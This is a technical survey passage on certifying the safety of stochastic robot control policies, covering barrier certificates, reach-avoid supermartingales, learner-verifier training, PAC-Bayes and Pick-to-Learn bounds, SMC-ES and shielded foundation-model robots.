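The verifier of Wicker and colleagues works backwards from the goal and loses part of its bound at every step. Other methods look for a single function that gives every state a number, roughly a measure of danger. If the number is low where the robot starts, high wherever it would fail, and tends to decrease as the robot moves, then the robot probably never fails. Such a function is called a certificate, and a computer can check its properties by looking one step ahead from each state, without working out what happens over a whole run. The methods below take the equations of motion and the noise distribution as known, and their bounds hold for that assumed model.

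### Barrier certificates

Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2019), in *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates*, built policies around a function B that is never negative and meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ γ in every starting state x.
- B(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state x.
- In every state x there is an action after which the average value of B at the next state is at most B(x) + c.

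The policy chooses actions that raise B by at most c per step on average, so the probability of entering an unsafe state within T steps is at most γ + cT. To see why, suppose each run stops early if B reaches 1 or more, as it does in every unsafe state. B starts at no more than γ, so its expected value at the end of the run is at most γ + cT. Since B is never negative, the probability that it ends at 1 or more is also at most γ + cT, by Markov's inequality. The certified lower bound L on the probability of staying safe is therefore 1 − γ − cT.

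Jagtap and colleagues find B and the policy by restricting both to polynomials and using sum-of-squares optimisation. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials is never negative, and a solver can search for such a decomposition efficiently. Each condition on B requires some polynomial to be non-negative over a region, so the solver can search for the coefficients of B and the policy together while lowering c and γ in turn. The resulting safety bound may be loose, because the solver misses any certificate that needs a higher degree than the one chosen.

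In one test, a heated room starts between 21 and 22 °C and has to stay between 20 and 23 °C for about four hours, in steps of five minutes. The solver returned a polynomial rule for the heater valve, with L = 0.9281. (The published γ of 0.015625 and c of 0.00125 give 0.9231 over 49 steps, so one of these figures may be a misprint.) Jagtap and colleagues then passed the policy to FAUST², which divides the temperature range into small intervals and calculates the probability of failure to within a known error. The result was between 0.036 and 0.055 per cent. The certificate's upper bound was 7.2 per cent, at least 130 times as high.

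FAUST² also synthesised a policy for the same room, with a failure probability of at most 0.000016 per cent. The polynomial policy fails at least 2,300 times as often, although the difference is less than 0.06 percentage points. The comparison is uneven, because only the FAUST² policy can change its rule from step to step. Still, the search for a polynomial policy stopped a long way from the safest policy, and the bound of 0.93 was far too loose to show this. Neither paper on Bayesian neural networks makes this kind of comparison.

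Once the policy is settled, Jagtap and colleagues recommend keeping it fixed and searching again for the certificate alone. During synthesis, one certificate may have to cover several tasks. If the policy must keep out of two regions at some stage, a shared certificate B must be at least 1 on both. With the policy fixed, each region can have its own B, which can be lower elsewhere. The old certificate remains valid for the fixed policy, so the best new bound can't be worse. Any rise in L at this point comes entirely from the verification. Anyone choosing between two policies should compare their recomputed bounds.

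### Reach-avoid supermartingales

The term cT grows with the length of the run. With the c and γ of the heating example, L falls to zero after 787 steps. A barrier certificate of this kind also proves nothing about reaching a goal. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, dealt with both problems. The user first picks a threshold ρ below 1, the probability to be certified. A reach-avoid supermartingale is then a continuous function V, never negative, with these properties:

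- V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state.
- For some fixed ε > 0, in every state outside the goal where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − ρ), the average value of V at the next state is at most V(x) − ε.

For ρ = 0.9, V is at most 1 where the robot starts and at least 10 at the furniture. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value, like the purse of a gambler who plays at fair or unfavourable odds. A gambler who starts with one coin and can't borrow has at most a one in ten chance of ever holding ten. The proof for the robot uses the same reasoning:

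1. Follow V along a run, and stop when the robot enters the goal or V reaches λ = 1/(1 − ρ). Until then, the average of V never rises.
2. Pick any number of steps n. The average of V at step n, or at the stop if that comes sooner, is at most its starting value, which is at most 1.
3. Let q be the probability that V reaches λ by step n. Those runs contribute at least λq to the average. The others contribute at least zero, because V is never negative. So λq ≤ 1.
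4. This holds for every n, so V ever reaches λ before the goal with a probability of at most 1/λ = 1 − ρ. V is at least λ in every unsafe state, so the robot enters one before the goal with no greater probability.
5. The run has to stop eventually. Each step lowers the average of V by at least ε, and V has at most 1 to lose, so the expected number of steps is at most 1/ε.
6. The robot therefore reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state with a probability of at least ρ.

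Steps 2 to 4 are the maximal inequality for non-negative supermartingales. For step 5, Žikelić and colleagues use a convergence theorem, but the count above is enough. V/λ is a barrier certificate with γ = 1 − ρ and c = 0, and it also has the steady decrease that brings the robot to the goal. The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound, so the method avoids the bias towards short routes that Wicker and colleagues' formula has.

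### The learner-verifier loop

Žikelić and colleagues represent both V and the policy as neural networks, and find them with a program that alternates between a learner and a verifier. They first train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the goal and −1 in unsafe states. The program then repeats three steps.

1. The learner trains both networks to reduce a loss, which adds up the violations of the three conditions at a finite list of states. It estimates the average over the noise from random draws.
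2. The verifier lays a grid over the state space and checks the conditions for all states, including those between the grid points.
3. If everything passes, the program stops and the policy has a certified bound of ρ. Otherwise the verifier adds the states where the check failed to the learner's list, refines the grid and returns to step 1.

This is counterexample-guided training. If the time limit runs out first, the program returns "unknown".

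A finite grid can settle the matter for infinitely many states because of Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If a function has a Lipschitz constant of 5, moving the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.05. Let L_f, L_π and L_V be the constants of the equations of motion, the policy and the certificate, and consider a state within a distance τ of a grid point. Its action differs from the grid point's by at most L_π τ, so its next state differs by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and V there by at most L_V L_f(L_π + 1)τ. V at the state itself may be lower by L_V τ. The decrease condition therefore holds at all such states if, at the grid point, the average of V falls by more than τK, where

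K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

The verifier bounds that average from above by cutting the range of the noise into cells and applying interval bound propagation to each. It also uses intervals for the starting and unsafe states.

The optimiser minimises the loss, while the verifier's check only passes or fails. Sampling errors may degrade learning, but they can't invalidate a certificate that passes, because the verifier doesn't use the samples. The threshold ρ stays fixed during each run, so Žikelić and colleagues maximised the bound outside the loop. They ran the program with several values of ρ, for up to three hours each, and reported the highest one that passed.

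| Task | Safety considered afterwards | Safety and reachability together |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

The middle column comes from a simpler method. It first ignores the unsafe states and finds a function proving that the system reaches the goal with probability 1. It then takes whatever safety bound that function implies.

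### The pressure towards smooth policies

The constant K contains L_π, so policies whose actions change gradually from state to state are easier to verify. Suppose that L_f = 1 and L_V = 10, and that V falls by 0.1 per step on average. A policy with L_π = 1 gives K = 30 and needs a grid spacing below 0.0033, while one with L_π = 8 gives K = 100 and needs a spacing below 0.001. The second policy needs 11 times as many grid points in two dimensions and more than 120 times as many in four, so its check may run out of time even if it is the safer of the two. L_π is the policy's steepest slope anywhere in the state space, so one sharp swerve in a remote corner of the room requires a finer grid everywhere.

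The learner's loss passes this pressure on to the policy by penalising L_π and L_V when they exceed a set tolerance. Žikelić and colleagues explain that smaller constants allow a coarser grid and much faster verification. Whether this makes a robot less safe depends on the room. If avoiding a table requires a sudden turn, smoothness makes the robot less safe. But a smooth policy also reacts less to small errors in the measured position, which the model leaves out, so the physical robot could benefit.

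One experiment gives some idea of how much the policy has to change. Žikelić and colleagues cut the initial reinforcement learning from 100 iterations to 20, then tried to certify the resulting policies. With the policy fixed, the program failed on all three tasks. When the learner could adjust the policy too, it certified 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. They describe this as repairing unsafe policies. That may be right, but the published comparison lists only certified probabilities, without simulated success rates, so it doesn't show whether the initial policies were unsafe. Oddly, the linear system's bound was higher after the short initial training (96.7 per cent) than after the full training (93.3 per cent), which suggests that the highest passing threshold depends a good deal on how the training happens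 to go.

### Logarithmic certificates

High thresholds also make the certificate steep, because V must rise from at most 1 in the starting states to at least 1/(1 − ρ) in the unsafe ones. If those sets are a distance of 1 apart, L_V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) − 1. This is 9 for ρ = 0.9 but 999,999 for ρ = 0.999999, which would require an infeasibly fine grid.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train a network W to play the part of the logarithm of V. W is at most 0 in the starting states and at least ln(1/(1 − ρ)) in the unsafe ones, so for ρ = 0.999999 its Lipschitz constant only has to be at least 13.8. The decrease condition becomes

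ln E[exp W(x′)] ≤ W(x) − ε,

where x′ is the next state. If W meets these conditions, exp W is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale and the earlier proof applies unchanged.

The saving comes in the grid check, as an example from Badings and colleagues illustrates. Take ρ = 0.9999 and a grid point where W = 5, so that V = exp 5 = 148.4. Let the constant K for W be 20 and the grid spacing 0.001. V can change up to 10,000 times as fast as W, so a check on V subtracts 0.001 × 200,000 = 200 and requires the average at the next state to be below −51.6. No function that is never negative can satisfy this. A check on W subtracts 0.02 inside the exponential, and requires the average of exp W to be below exp 4.98 = 145.5. To match that, the check on V would need a grid more than 60 times finer in each dimension. (The paper attaches the value 20 to the constant for V, but its results follow only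 if the value belongs to W.)

For a given function W, the new logarithmic decrease condition is harder to meet than a plain decrease of the average, because ln E[exp W] is never less than E[W] by Jensen's inequality. Suppose W is 2 now and will be 0 or 3.5 with equal probability. Its average falls to 1.75, but ln E[exp W] is 2.84, so the logarithmic condition fails. The paper states the inequality correctly but concludes that the condition is easier to satisfy. This must be a slip, since the paper argues in its next sentence that the smaller threshold makes up for the added difficulty in practice.

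A programmer who followed the slip and checked only the average of W would write an unsound verifier. If W + 1 starts at 1 or less and is never negative, the maximal inequality guarantees only that the failure probability is at most 1/14.8, or 6.8 per cent, while the certified bound would be 0.0001 per cent.

Badings and colleagues also estimate Lipschitz constants more accurately. The usual method multiplies one number per layer of the network, which assumes that the worst case in every layer occurs at once. For a small network in their paper, this gives 10, while their method gives the exact value, 4. Their verifier also distinguishes states where the certificate definitely fails from states where the grid may just be too coarse. When it finds only the second kind, it refines the grid locally and leaves the networks unchanged. Both changes reduce the pressure to alter the policy, because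 the verifier does more to obtain a certificate.

The table compares their full method with their own version of the plain one. Each entry summarises ten random seeds, each limited to 30 minutes, and a threshold counts as verified if at most two seeds timed out.

| Task | Plain certificate: highest ρ verified | Average time | New method: average time for ρ = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 0.999 | 699 s | 42 s |
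| Linear system, harder layout | none | – | 175 s |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.8 | 721 s | 137 s |
| Collision avoidance | 0.8 | 252 s | 137 s |

These tasks all have two state dimensions. In three dimensions, the method certified 0.999999 for one system in about eight minutes, and 0.9999 but no higher for a planar robot. In four dimensions, it reached 0.9999 within 90 minutes for five of ten seeds.

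On three tasks from Žikelić and colleagues, the certified failure probability fell from between 7 and 10 per cent to one in a million. The policies are unlikely to have improved by that much. The plain method, with the same kind of initial training, still stalled at 0.8 on two of the tasks, so most of the gain probably came from tighter verification. The 2022 policies were therefore probably much safer than their certificates implied.

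With a bound of 0.999999, the preference for smoothness can lower the safety probability in the model by at most a millionth, but it still affects which policies the program can certify in reasonable time. For the results above, Badings and colleagues penalised large Lipschitz constants during initial training. They also started from policies trained without the penalty by four other reinforcement learning algorithms, and could certify most of them at 0.999999 after joint training. Longer initial training tended to slow the verification. On collision avoidance, with one choice of settings, the program certified policies from two of the algorithms when they had 10,000 or 100,000 steps of initial training, but not when they had a million. Badings and colleagues suspect that these policies were over-trained for reward. That would fit the preference for smoothness if the extra training made the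 policies less smooth.

### Making the check the training loss

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) merges the learner and the verifier. It studies stochastic differential equations, which describe motion in continuous time with noise acting at every instant. The decrease condition therefore uses the average rate of change of V, rather than its average at the next step. In one dimension, with drift f and noise strength g, that rate is f V′ + ½ g² V″, and it must be negative everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe region. The other conditions carry over. If V is at most 1 in the starting states and at least β in the unsafe ones, the certified bound is 1 − 1/β.

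Their program divides the state space into cells. In each cell, interval bound propagation gives worst-case values for V and its rate of change, and the loss adds up how far these values violate the conditions. When the loss reaches zero, every condition holds in every cell, so the certificate is valid without a separate check. During training, the program splits cells that still violate a condition and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a comfortable margin.

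Kong and colleagues trained controllers and certificates together on four systems, using a threshold of 0.95. An inverted pendulum took about five minutes and 3,944 cells, while a three-dimensional model of the XV-15, a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft, took almost 23 hours and 167,411 cells. All four controllers succeeded in every simulated run, so the certified 0.95 probably understates their safety by nearly 0.05.

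The change affects how a policy adapts to its verifier. In the loop of Žikelić and colleagues, verification influences the policy through a list of failed states, the safety margin in the loss and a penalty on steep slopes. Here the gradient runs through the interval arithmetic, so every update adjusts the policy to improve the worst-case bounds. Earlier sections gave reasons to expect simpler behaviour from this, because intervals penalise actions that depend strongly on position. In the only available comparison, the XV-15 controller did use smoother inputs than a controller trained on sampled states. The controllers are also small by design. The pendulum's has a single hidden layer of eight neurons, and the one for the chaotic Lorenz system is a linear rule.

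Cells become too numerous beyond about five dimensions, where certifying a fixed controller took 32 hours. For larger systems, Kong and colleagues offer a weaker method that does maximise the bound directly. It requires the conditions to hold only at randomly sampled states, and adjusts the last layer of V to make β as large as possible. With a million samples, it produced a bound of 0.999994 in ten dimensions after 94 seconds. The conditions may still fail on states with up to 0.013 per cent of the sampling probability in total, and Kong and colleagues say the bound depends on the conditions holding there too.

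In ten dimensions, a set that small by volume can still be wide. A cube around the goal with sides two-fifths as long as the domain's would be small enough, and the goal's own sides are only a quarter as long. If the set were such a cube, every run would have to cross states where the conditions may fail.

### What an optimiser could exploit

If the check is sound, training can't produce a false bound for the assumed model, but it can exploit what the conditions leave out. The decrease condition stops applying once the robot reaches the goal. A policy could touch the doorway, reverse into the table and keep a valid certificate, because the specification only requires the robot to arrive safely. The conditions also set no deadline. The expected time to arrive is at most 1/ε steps, and ε can be as small as the training makes it, so a robot that takes hours can have the same certificate as one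 that crosses in a minute. An engineer who cares about the robot's speed or what it does after arriving has to write that into the specification.

If the check is unsound, repeated training becomes a search for violations that the check misses. For example, Žikelić and colleagues' program requires the user to supply L_f. If the value is too low, K is too small, and the conditions can fail between grid points that all pass. The learner's list starts out as the points of a grid, so training removes violations at those points but is less likely to remove the ones in between. Badings and colleagues draw fresh random states throughout training, which makes this problem less likely.

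A second method in the paper by Jagtap and colleagues has a weakness of this sort. For heaters with only three valve settings, the program fits B at a list of temperatures, then uses numerical optimisation to look for a temperature where the conditions fail. It produced a bound of 0.9766 in about four minutes. But the search can stop at a local optimum and miss a violation elsewhere. Each round adds the violations it finds to the list, so any that remain when it finds no more are ones it can't find. Jagtap and colleagues advise restarting the search from many points and finishing with a rigorous interval-based check.

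The barrier formula gives an estimate of the harm, which depends on the size of the violation. If an undetected error lets the average of V rise by at most δ per step, the probability of failure within T steps is at most (1 − ρ)(1 + δT). Rounding errors with δ = 10⁻⁶ raise this bound by only 0.005 per cent of its original value over 50 steps. A missed region where V jumps sharply is far more serious, since a policy that sends every run through it would pass the check and could fail every time. The program of Kong and colleagues might reach such a region fastest. If a bug makes the worst-case values in some cells look better than they are, the loss is lower there, and gradient descent moves the policy to exploit the bug.

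## Policies certified by sampled trials

The methods of the previous section need the equations of motion, and a computer has to check their conditions across the whole state space. An engineer can avoid both requirements by running the policy many times and counting the failures. This gives a statistical certificate that, with confidence 1 − δ, the policy fails with probability at most ε, so the certified lower bound L is 1 − ε. Trials in a simulator bound the model safety probability p_M, while trials on the physical machine bound p itself, provided that later use resembles the trials. But a statistical bound can be false with a small probability δ, so the argument that a search can't make a sound bound false doesn't apply to it.

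### A policy fixed before the trials

Suppose a robot crosses a room 100 times without failing. If its policy fails with probability ε on each trial, all 100 independent trials succeed with probability (1 − ε)^100. This is 5 per cent when ε is 2.95 per cent, and lower for any worse policy. An engineer who certifies a failure probability of "at most 2.95 per cent" after 100 clean trials will therefore wrongly certify a worse policy at most 5 per cent of the time. For n clean trials, the bound is ε = 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ is the maximum acceptable probability of wrongly certifying a worse policy.

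If some trials fail, the bound is higher. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give the rule for k failures in n trials, where ε solves

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n−i) = δ

and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer from a policy that fails with probability ε. Five failures in 100 trials give a bound of 10.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

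The confidence level describes the testing procedure, because the policy's failure probability is fixed and only the trial outcomes vary. The calculation therefore requires a policy that doesn't depend on those outcomes. If the engineer chose the policy because it did well in these same trials, its probability of passing all n of them is no longer (1 − ε)^n.

### Choosing the best of a thousand

Suppose a search program proposes 1,000 policies, each of which fails 5 per cent of the time, and tests each one in its own 100 trials. A single policy passes all 100 with probability 0.95^100 = 0.0059. On average, about six of the 1,000 policies pass every trial, and at least one does with probability 0.997. The program picks one of these and applies the usual 95 per cent confidence bound, which certifies a failure probability of at most 2.95 per cent. This certificate is false because the policy's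 failure probability is 5 per cent, and nearly every repetition of the search would produce the same error.

This is the optimizer's curse. The candidates are equally good, so the winner's apparent advantage is entirely luck. Even if one of the thousand fails only 1 per cent of the time, it gets a clean record with probability 0.37, and several of the others usually get one too. A random choice among the clean records therefore finds the better candidate only about 6 per cent of the time.

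The simplest repair is to run the chosen policy in 100 new trials and compute the bound from those alone. The policy was chosen using only the earlier results, so the new trials did not influence the choice. It will probably fail about five of them, which gives a bound near 10 per cent. The new certificate is false only if the policy fails at most one of the new trials, which has a probability of 0.037.

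The other simple repair is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With δ = 0.05/1,000, 100 trials without a failure certify a failure probability of at most 9.4 per cent, which is true. This works because the chance that at least one of 1,000 certificates is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, even if the candidates share the same 100 trials. Similar policies tend to fail in the same trials, and then the correction is larger than necessary.

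The correction requires surprisingly few extra trials per candidate. Certifying a failure probability of at most 2.95 per cent takes 100 failure-free trials for a single policy, 331 for each of 1,000 candidates, and 562 for each of a million. But the number of candidates has to include every policy that the search could have tried. If the program uses its results to decide which policy to test next on the same trials, this includes the policies it would have tested after other results.

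### SMC-ES

A simulator can easily generate new trials. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, use them in a program that trains neural network policies and certifies them by statistical model checking (verification by random simulation). A scenario consists of a starting state and all the disturbances during a run. The program looks for a policy and the largest number γ such that, in every scenario, the policy breaks no safety constraint and earns a total reward of at least γ. It can't check every scenario, so it certifies that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of scenarios violate either requirement. The program therefore maximises a certified lower bound on reward, not on safety, which it treats as a condition.

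1. The program starts with a short list of representative scenarios.
2. A solver improves the policy on this list by an evolutionary strategy. It perturbs the network's weights at random, simulates each variant, and moves the weights towards the variants that did better. Violations of the constraints count against a variant.
3. The solver returns its best policy and the lowest reward that this policy earned on the list. The program lowers that number by a small tolerance to get γ.
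4. The verifier draws new random scenarios and runs the policy in them. If the policy passes them all, the program stops and issues the certificate.
5. Otherwise the program adds scenarios that the policy failed to the list and returns to step 2.

The loop resembles the one used by Žikelić and colleagues, but with random draws instead of a grid. The verifier draws new scenarios after the policy and γ are fixed. This deals with the main selection problem, because a policy that has only adapted to the listed scenarios has no advantage at step 4.

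A smaller problem remains, because the program can return to step 4 many times and stops at the first success. The published proof applies the guarantee for a single check to whichever policy the program returns. But if 20 policies in a row are too dangerous, and each has a 1 per cent chance of passing its check, the program certifies a bad policy with a probability of 18 per cent. Curcio and colleagues use the same δ at every check and state no correction for the number of checks. One remedy is to limit the error probability of the j-th check to δ/(j(j + 1)), because these values never add up to more than δ. With ε and δ both at 1 per cent, as in the experiments, a single check needs 459 clean scenarios, while a corrected twentieth check would need 1,060.

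The omission probably had little effect on the reported results. Curcio and colleagues say that a certificate required well over 1,000 consecutive successes. A policy that fails more than 1 per cent of the time has a probability below 0.00005 of passing 1,000 scenarios in a row, so the chance of a false certificate across 200 such checks is less than 1 per cent. If every check was that long, the stated confidence holds, although the proof doesn't establish it.

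The main benchmarks are simulated walking robots. The table compares the certified reward with the highest figure that Curcio and colleagues quote for any other method.

| Robot | SMC-ES, certified γ | Best uncertified average |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 10,133 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 7,397 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 4,104 |

The certified figures are more demanding, since the policy has to reach γ in at least 99 per cent of scenarios. For the humanoid, the average reward would still exceed 12,100 if the policy earned nothing in the other 1 per cent. In this case, at least, maximising a certified bound didn't lead to a weaker policy. The result for the ant is less clear, because its policy may earn much more on average than its bound, and the paper doesn't report that average.

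Curcio and colleagues also applied their verifier to 25 published policies for the same four robots, checking only safety, and 19 failed. In other tasks, the reward encouraged the robots to run faster than a speed limit allowed. The program certified policies for all six robots in these tasks, and did so again when small random errors were added to the sensors and motors. It required a lot of computation, taking 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors (roughly 10,900 hours of processor time) for the humanoid, while other methods took 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics card.

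The certificate allows the humanoid to fall from one starting state in a hundred, so it does not support the paper's claim that the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state". The certificate also counts failed scenarios without weighting them by severity, so it treats a stumble and a disaster alike.

### Bounds that a search may minimise

Fresh trials are hard to set aside when the data are recorded flights or real objects, because training can't use any trial kept for testing. Correcting for the number of candidates doesn't help much either if the policy is a neural network. A network with only a thousand 32-bit weights has 2^32,000 possible settings, so certifying a bound of 1 per cent would take about 2.2 million clean trials.

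PAC-Bayes bounds avoid treating all those settings alike. Before seeing the data, the engineer chooses a distribution P over policies, called the prior. After seeing the data, the engineer picks another distribution Q, and the robot draws its policy at random from Q. Let F(Q) be the failure probability averaged over policies drawn from Q, and F̂(Q) the same average over the N recorded trials. A common version of the bound, due to McAllester, holds with confidence 1 − δ:

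F(Q) ≤ F̂(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from the prior P. For a list of policies, it is the sum of Q(π) ln(Q(π)/P(π)). If P is uniform over m policies and Q puts all its weight on one of them, KL equals ln m. This recovers the correction for m candidates in a slightly different form.

The inequality holds for every Q at once, so a search can minimise the right-hand side and the result is still a valid bound. The guarantee is the statistical counterpart of a verifier that is sound for every policy, except that with probability δ the whole collection of bounds can fail together.

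In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018) trained robots this way. They assumed that the robot's surroundings, such as obstacle layouts or objects to grasp, come from an unknown distribution, and that engineers have a set of examples from it. They minimised the bound by convex optimisation for a finite list of policies and by gradient descent for neural networks. A ground robot trained on 1,000 simulated obstacle courses had a guaranteed collision-free crossing rate of 87.9 per cent. A robot arm trained on 2,000 objects had a guaranteed success rate of 70.6 per cent on new ones.

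Majumdar and colleagues also flew a small drone whose policy had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6 per cent, based on simulated courses. It succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. This agrees with the guarantee but tests it only weakly, since 18 successes in 20 certify a success rate of only at least 71.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The guarantee also assumes that real courses resemble the simulated ones, and they offer an extension for when the two distributions differ. Many others have since used PAC-Bayes bounds in robot learning. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, describes their use as both certificates and training objectives.

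Minimising such a bound can favour a policy close to the prior over a safer one further away, much as policy B beat the safer policy A in the first section. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the penalty under the square root adds 0.097 to the bound when KL is 10, and 0.171 when KL is 50. The search will therefore choose a policy with a KL of 50 over one with a KL of 10 only if its observed failure rate is more than 7 percentage points lower. A good prior reduces the problem, but engineers often have to set aside some of the data to find one.

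The guarantee also concerns the average failure probability over policies drawn from Q. Suppose Q gives 90 per cent of its weight to a perfect policy and 10 per cent to one that always crashes. The average failure probability is 10 per cent, but a robot that draws the bad policy and keeps it will crash every time. Some versions of the theorem cover a single drawn policy, but their bounds include extra error terms.

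### Pick-to-Learn

Pick-to-Learn, a method by Paccagnan and colleagues, works with any training algorithm and a set of recorded scenarios. Its bound depends on how few of those scenarios are enough to determine the policy.

1. Start with some initial policy and an empty training list T.
2. Test the current policy on every scenario outside T.
3. If it meets the specification in all of them, stop.
4. Otherwise move the scenario with the worst failure into T, retrain on T, and return to step 2.

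The final policy depends only on the k scenarios in T, and it has passed the other N − k. If the engineers had fixed T in advance, those others would count as fresh trials. But the program chose T by looking at the results, so the bound must account for that choice. A crude correction adds up the chance of a false certificate over all possible lists of k scenarios. For any particular list, a policy that fails with probability above ε passes the other scenarios with probability at most (1 − ε)^(N−k). There are C(N, k) such lists, so the chance that any of them gives a false certificate is at most C(N, k)(1 − ε)^(N−k).

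The published theorem is sharper. It uses the fact that removing some of the scenarios outside T and running the procedure again produces the same T and the same policy. The bound is the solution ε of

(δ/N) Σ_{m=k}^{N−1} [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] (1 − ε)^(−(N−m)) = 1.

For N = 500 and δ = 0.01, this formula gives 1.3 per cent when k = 0, 3.3 per cent when k = 5 and 7.7 per cent when k = 20. The crude correction, adjusted for not knowing k in advance, gives about 7.2 per cent when k = 5. A separate test of 495 trials without a failure would give 0.9 per cent, but the engineers would need 495 scenarios not used in the design.

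The theorem holds for any training algorithm, including a heuristic or a solver that often stops before finding the best answer. It requires the scenarios to be drawn independently from the distribution that the policy will encounter in use.

The bound from one run of Pick-to-Learn accounts for how the algorithm selects data, but not for engineers who try several training algorithms and keep the best certificate. Paccagnan and colleagues say that δ must then be multiplied by the number of attempts. They also describe a way to optimise the bound. The program extends T one scenario at a time up to N, computes a bound at each length, and keeps the lowest. Any unused scenario that a policy still fails counts towards k. All N bounds hold together with confidence 1 − Nδ. They call the effect of this correction marginal, because the bound depends on δ only through its logarithm. With 500 scenarios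 and k = 5, however, keeping the overall confidence at 99 per cent raises the bound from 3.3 to 5.0 per cent.

### Does minimising the bound cost safety?

Two of the benchmarks for Pick-to-Learn compare it with methods that choose the policy by its certified bound. Both also report the policies' actual failure rates, estimated from thousands of new simulated trials.

The first is a system with one state variable and a grid of 10,000 simple policies. A run fails if its cost exceeds a set limit. Paccagnan and colleagues repeated the experiment 10,000 times, using 128 recorded scenarios each time.

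| Method | Average bound on failure | Average actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-to-Learn | 0.294 | 0.164 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.353 | 0.179 |

The PAC-Bayes method minimised a bound on the failure probability itself, while Pick-to-Learn minimised average cost and still produced policies that failed less often. Paccagnan and colleagues suggest that a conservative bound leads the PAC-Bayes search away from policies that perform better on the data. That is plausible, but the difference is only 1.5 percentage points, and part of it may arise because the PAC-Bayes method draws its policy at random from Q.

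In the second, more telling comparison, a simulated drone has to reach a goal in gusty wind within 64 time steps without entering unsafe regions. The rival method uses the data to build a set of models that contains the true one with high confidence. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case success probability across these models and uses that probability as its certificate. Pick-to-Learn trains with the same planner but at a confidence setting of only 50 per cent, which makes the set of models much narrower. The low setting does not invalidate the certificate, because the certificate comes from the theorem afterwards.

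With 50 recorded wind sequences, the average certified success probability was above 64 per cent for Pick-to-Learn and 38 per cent for the competing method. The Pick-to-Learn policies also succeeded more often in the new trials, especially when data were scarce. In this comparison, maximising a loose bound gave a less safe policy than planning less cautiously and computing the certificate separately.

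In the other two benchmarks, Pick-to-Learn found a region that contains an oscillator's final state with high probability, and designed controllers for linear systems with uncertain parameters. The region was more than 10 per cent smaller than the one from conformal prediction, a popular method that sets data aside for calibration. Paccagnan and colleagues ran conformal prediction with nine ways of splitting the data and kept the best result, which they note lowers its confidence from 99 to 91 per cent.

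### Error rates over inputs that the policy chooses

All these certificates count whole runs. In the benchmarks, the starting state and the disturbances don't depend on the policy, so it can't make easy scenarios more common. An error rate measured over states is different because the robot's actions determine which states it visits.

Suppose a checker approves or rejects actions and is wrong on 0.1 per cent of the input space. If the policy spends 20 per cent of its time in that region, the checker is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Training can cause this without any intent. If the checker wrongly approves a robot's short cut past a table, a search for fast, approved policies will tend to send the robot that way on every run. Similarly, if an agent decides when to use a tool, the tool's measured failure rate may not match its failure rate in use.

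Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, provide a bound that takes this into account. Their robots interpret instructions and camera pictures with foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad collections of text and images. These networks are too large to verify, so the large network passes a short list of numbers to a small one, with two layers of 32 units, that picks the action. The small network also receives simple safety readings, such as 11 distances from a laser scanner. The verifier checks that each rule, such as "do not drive forward if the distances straight ahead are below 0.2 metres", holds whatever numbers the large network sends.

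The verifier, an extension of the program ε-ProVe, divides the inputs into regions and certifies some of them as safe. Its guarantee is statistical. In the simulated tasks, the target is 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified volume is unsafe. Outside the certified regions, a runtime shield checks the small network's action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Inside them, the robot carries out the action directly, so it has no shield in a region that was wrongly certified.

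The bound on the shielded robot's rate of safety violations is

violation rate ≤ ρ · d̄ · μ,

where ρ is the unsafe share of the certified volume and μ is the certified share of the whole input space. The remaining factor, d̄, is the maximum occupancy density. It compares the share of time that the robot spends in a small region with that region's share of the volume, and takes the highest such ratio anywhere. In the example above, the robot spends 20 per cent of its time in 0.1 per cent of the space, so d̄ is at least 200. If ρμ is 0.001, the bound is at least 20 per cent, as it should be.

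The formula handles the problem correctly, but using it requires knowing d̄, and Corsi and colleagues report no value for it. In high dimensions, d̄ is likely to be very large. If each of the 11 distance readings stays within half of its possible range, the robot spends all its time in 1/2,048 of the volume, so d̄ is at least 2,048. With ρ = 0.005 and the 78.9 per cent certified volume of one indoor task, the bound on the violation rate is then at least 8, which is uninformative because the rate can't exceed 1.

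Corsi and colleagues use the same factor, d̄, to bound how often the robot enters the uncertified region. The bound is d̄ multiplied by that region's volume. They conclude that developers should enlarge the certified volume to leave less room for the shield to interfere, but their own results show that volume can be a poor guide.

| Task | Certified volume | Steps overridden | Success without shield → with shield |
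|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100.0% → 100.0% |
| Indoor, custom network | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% → 71.3% |
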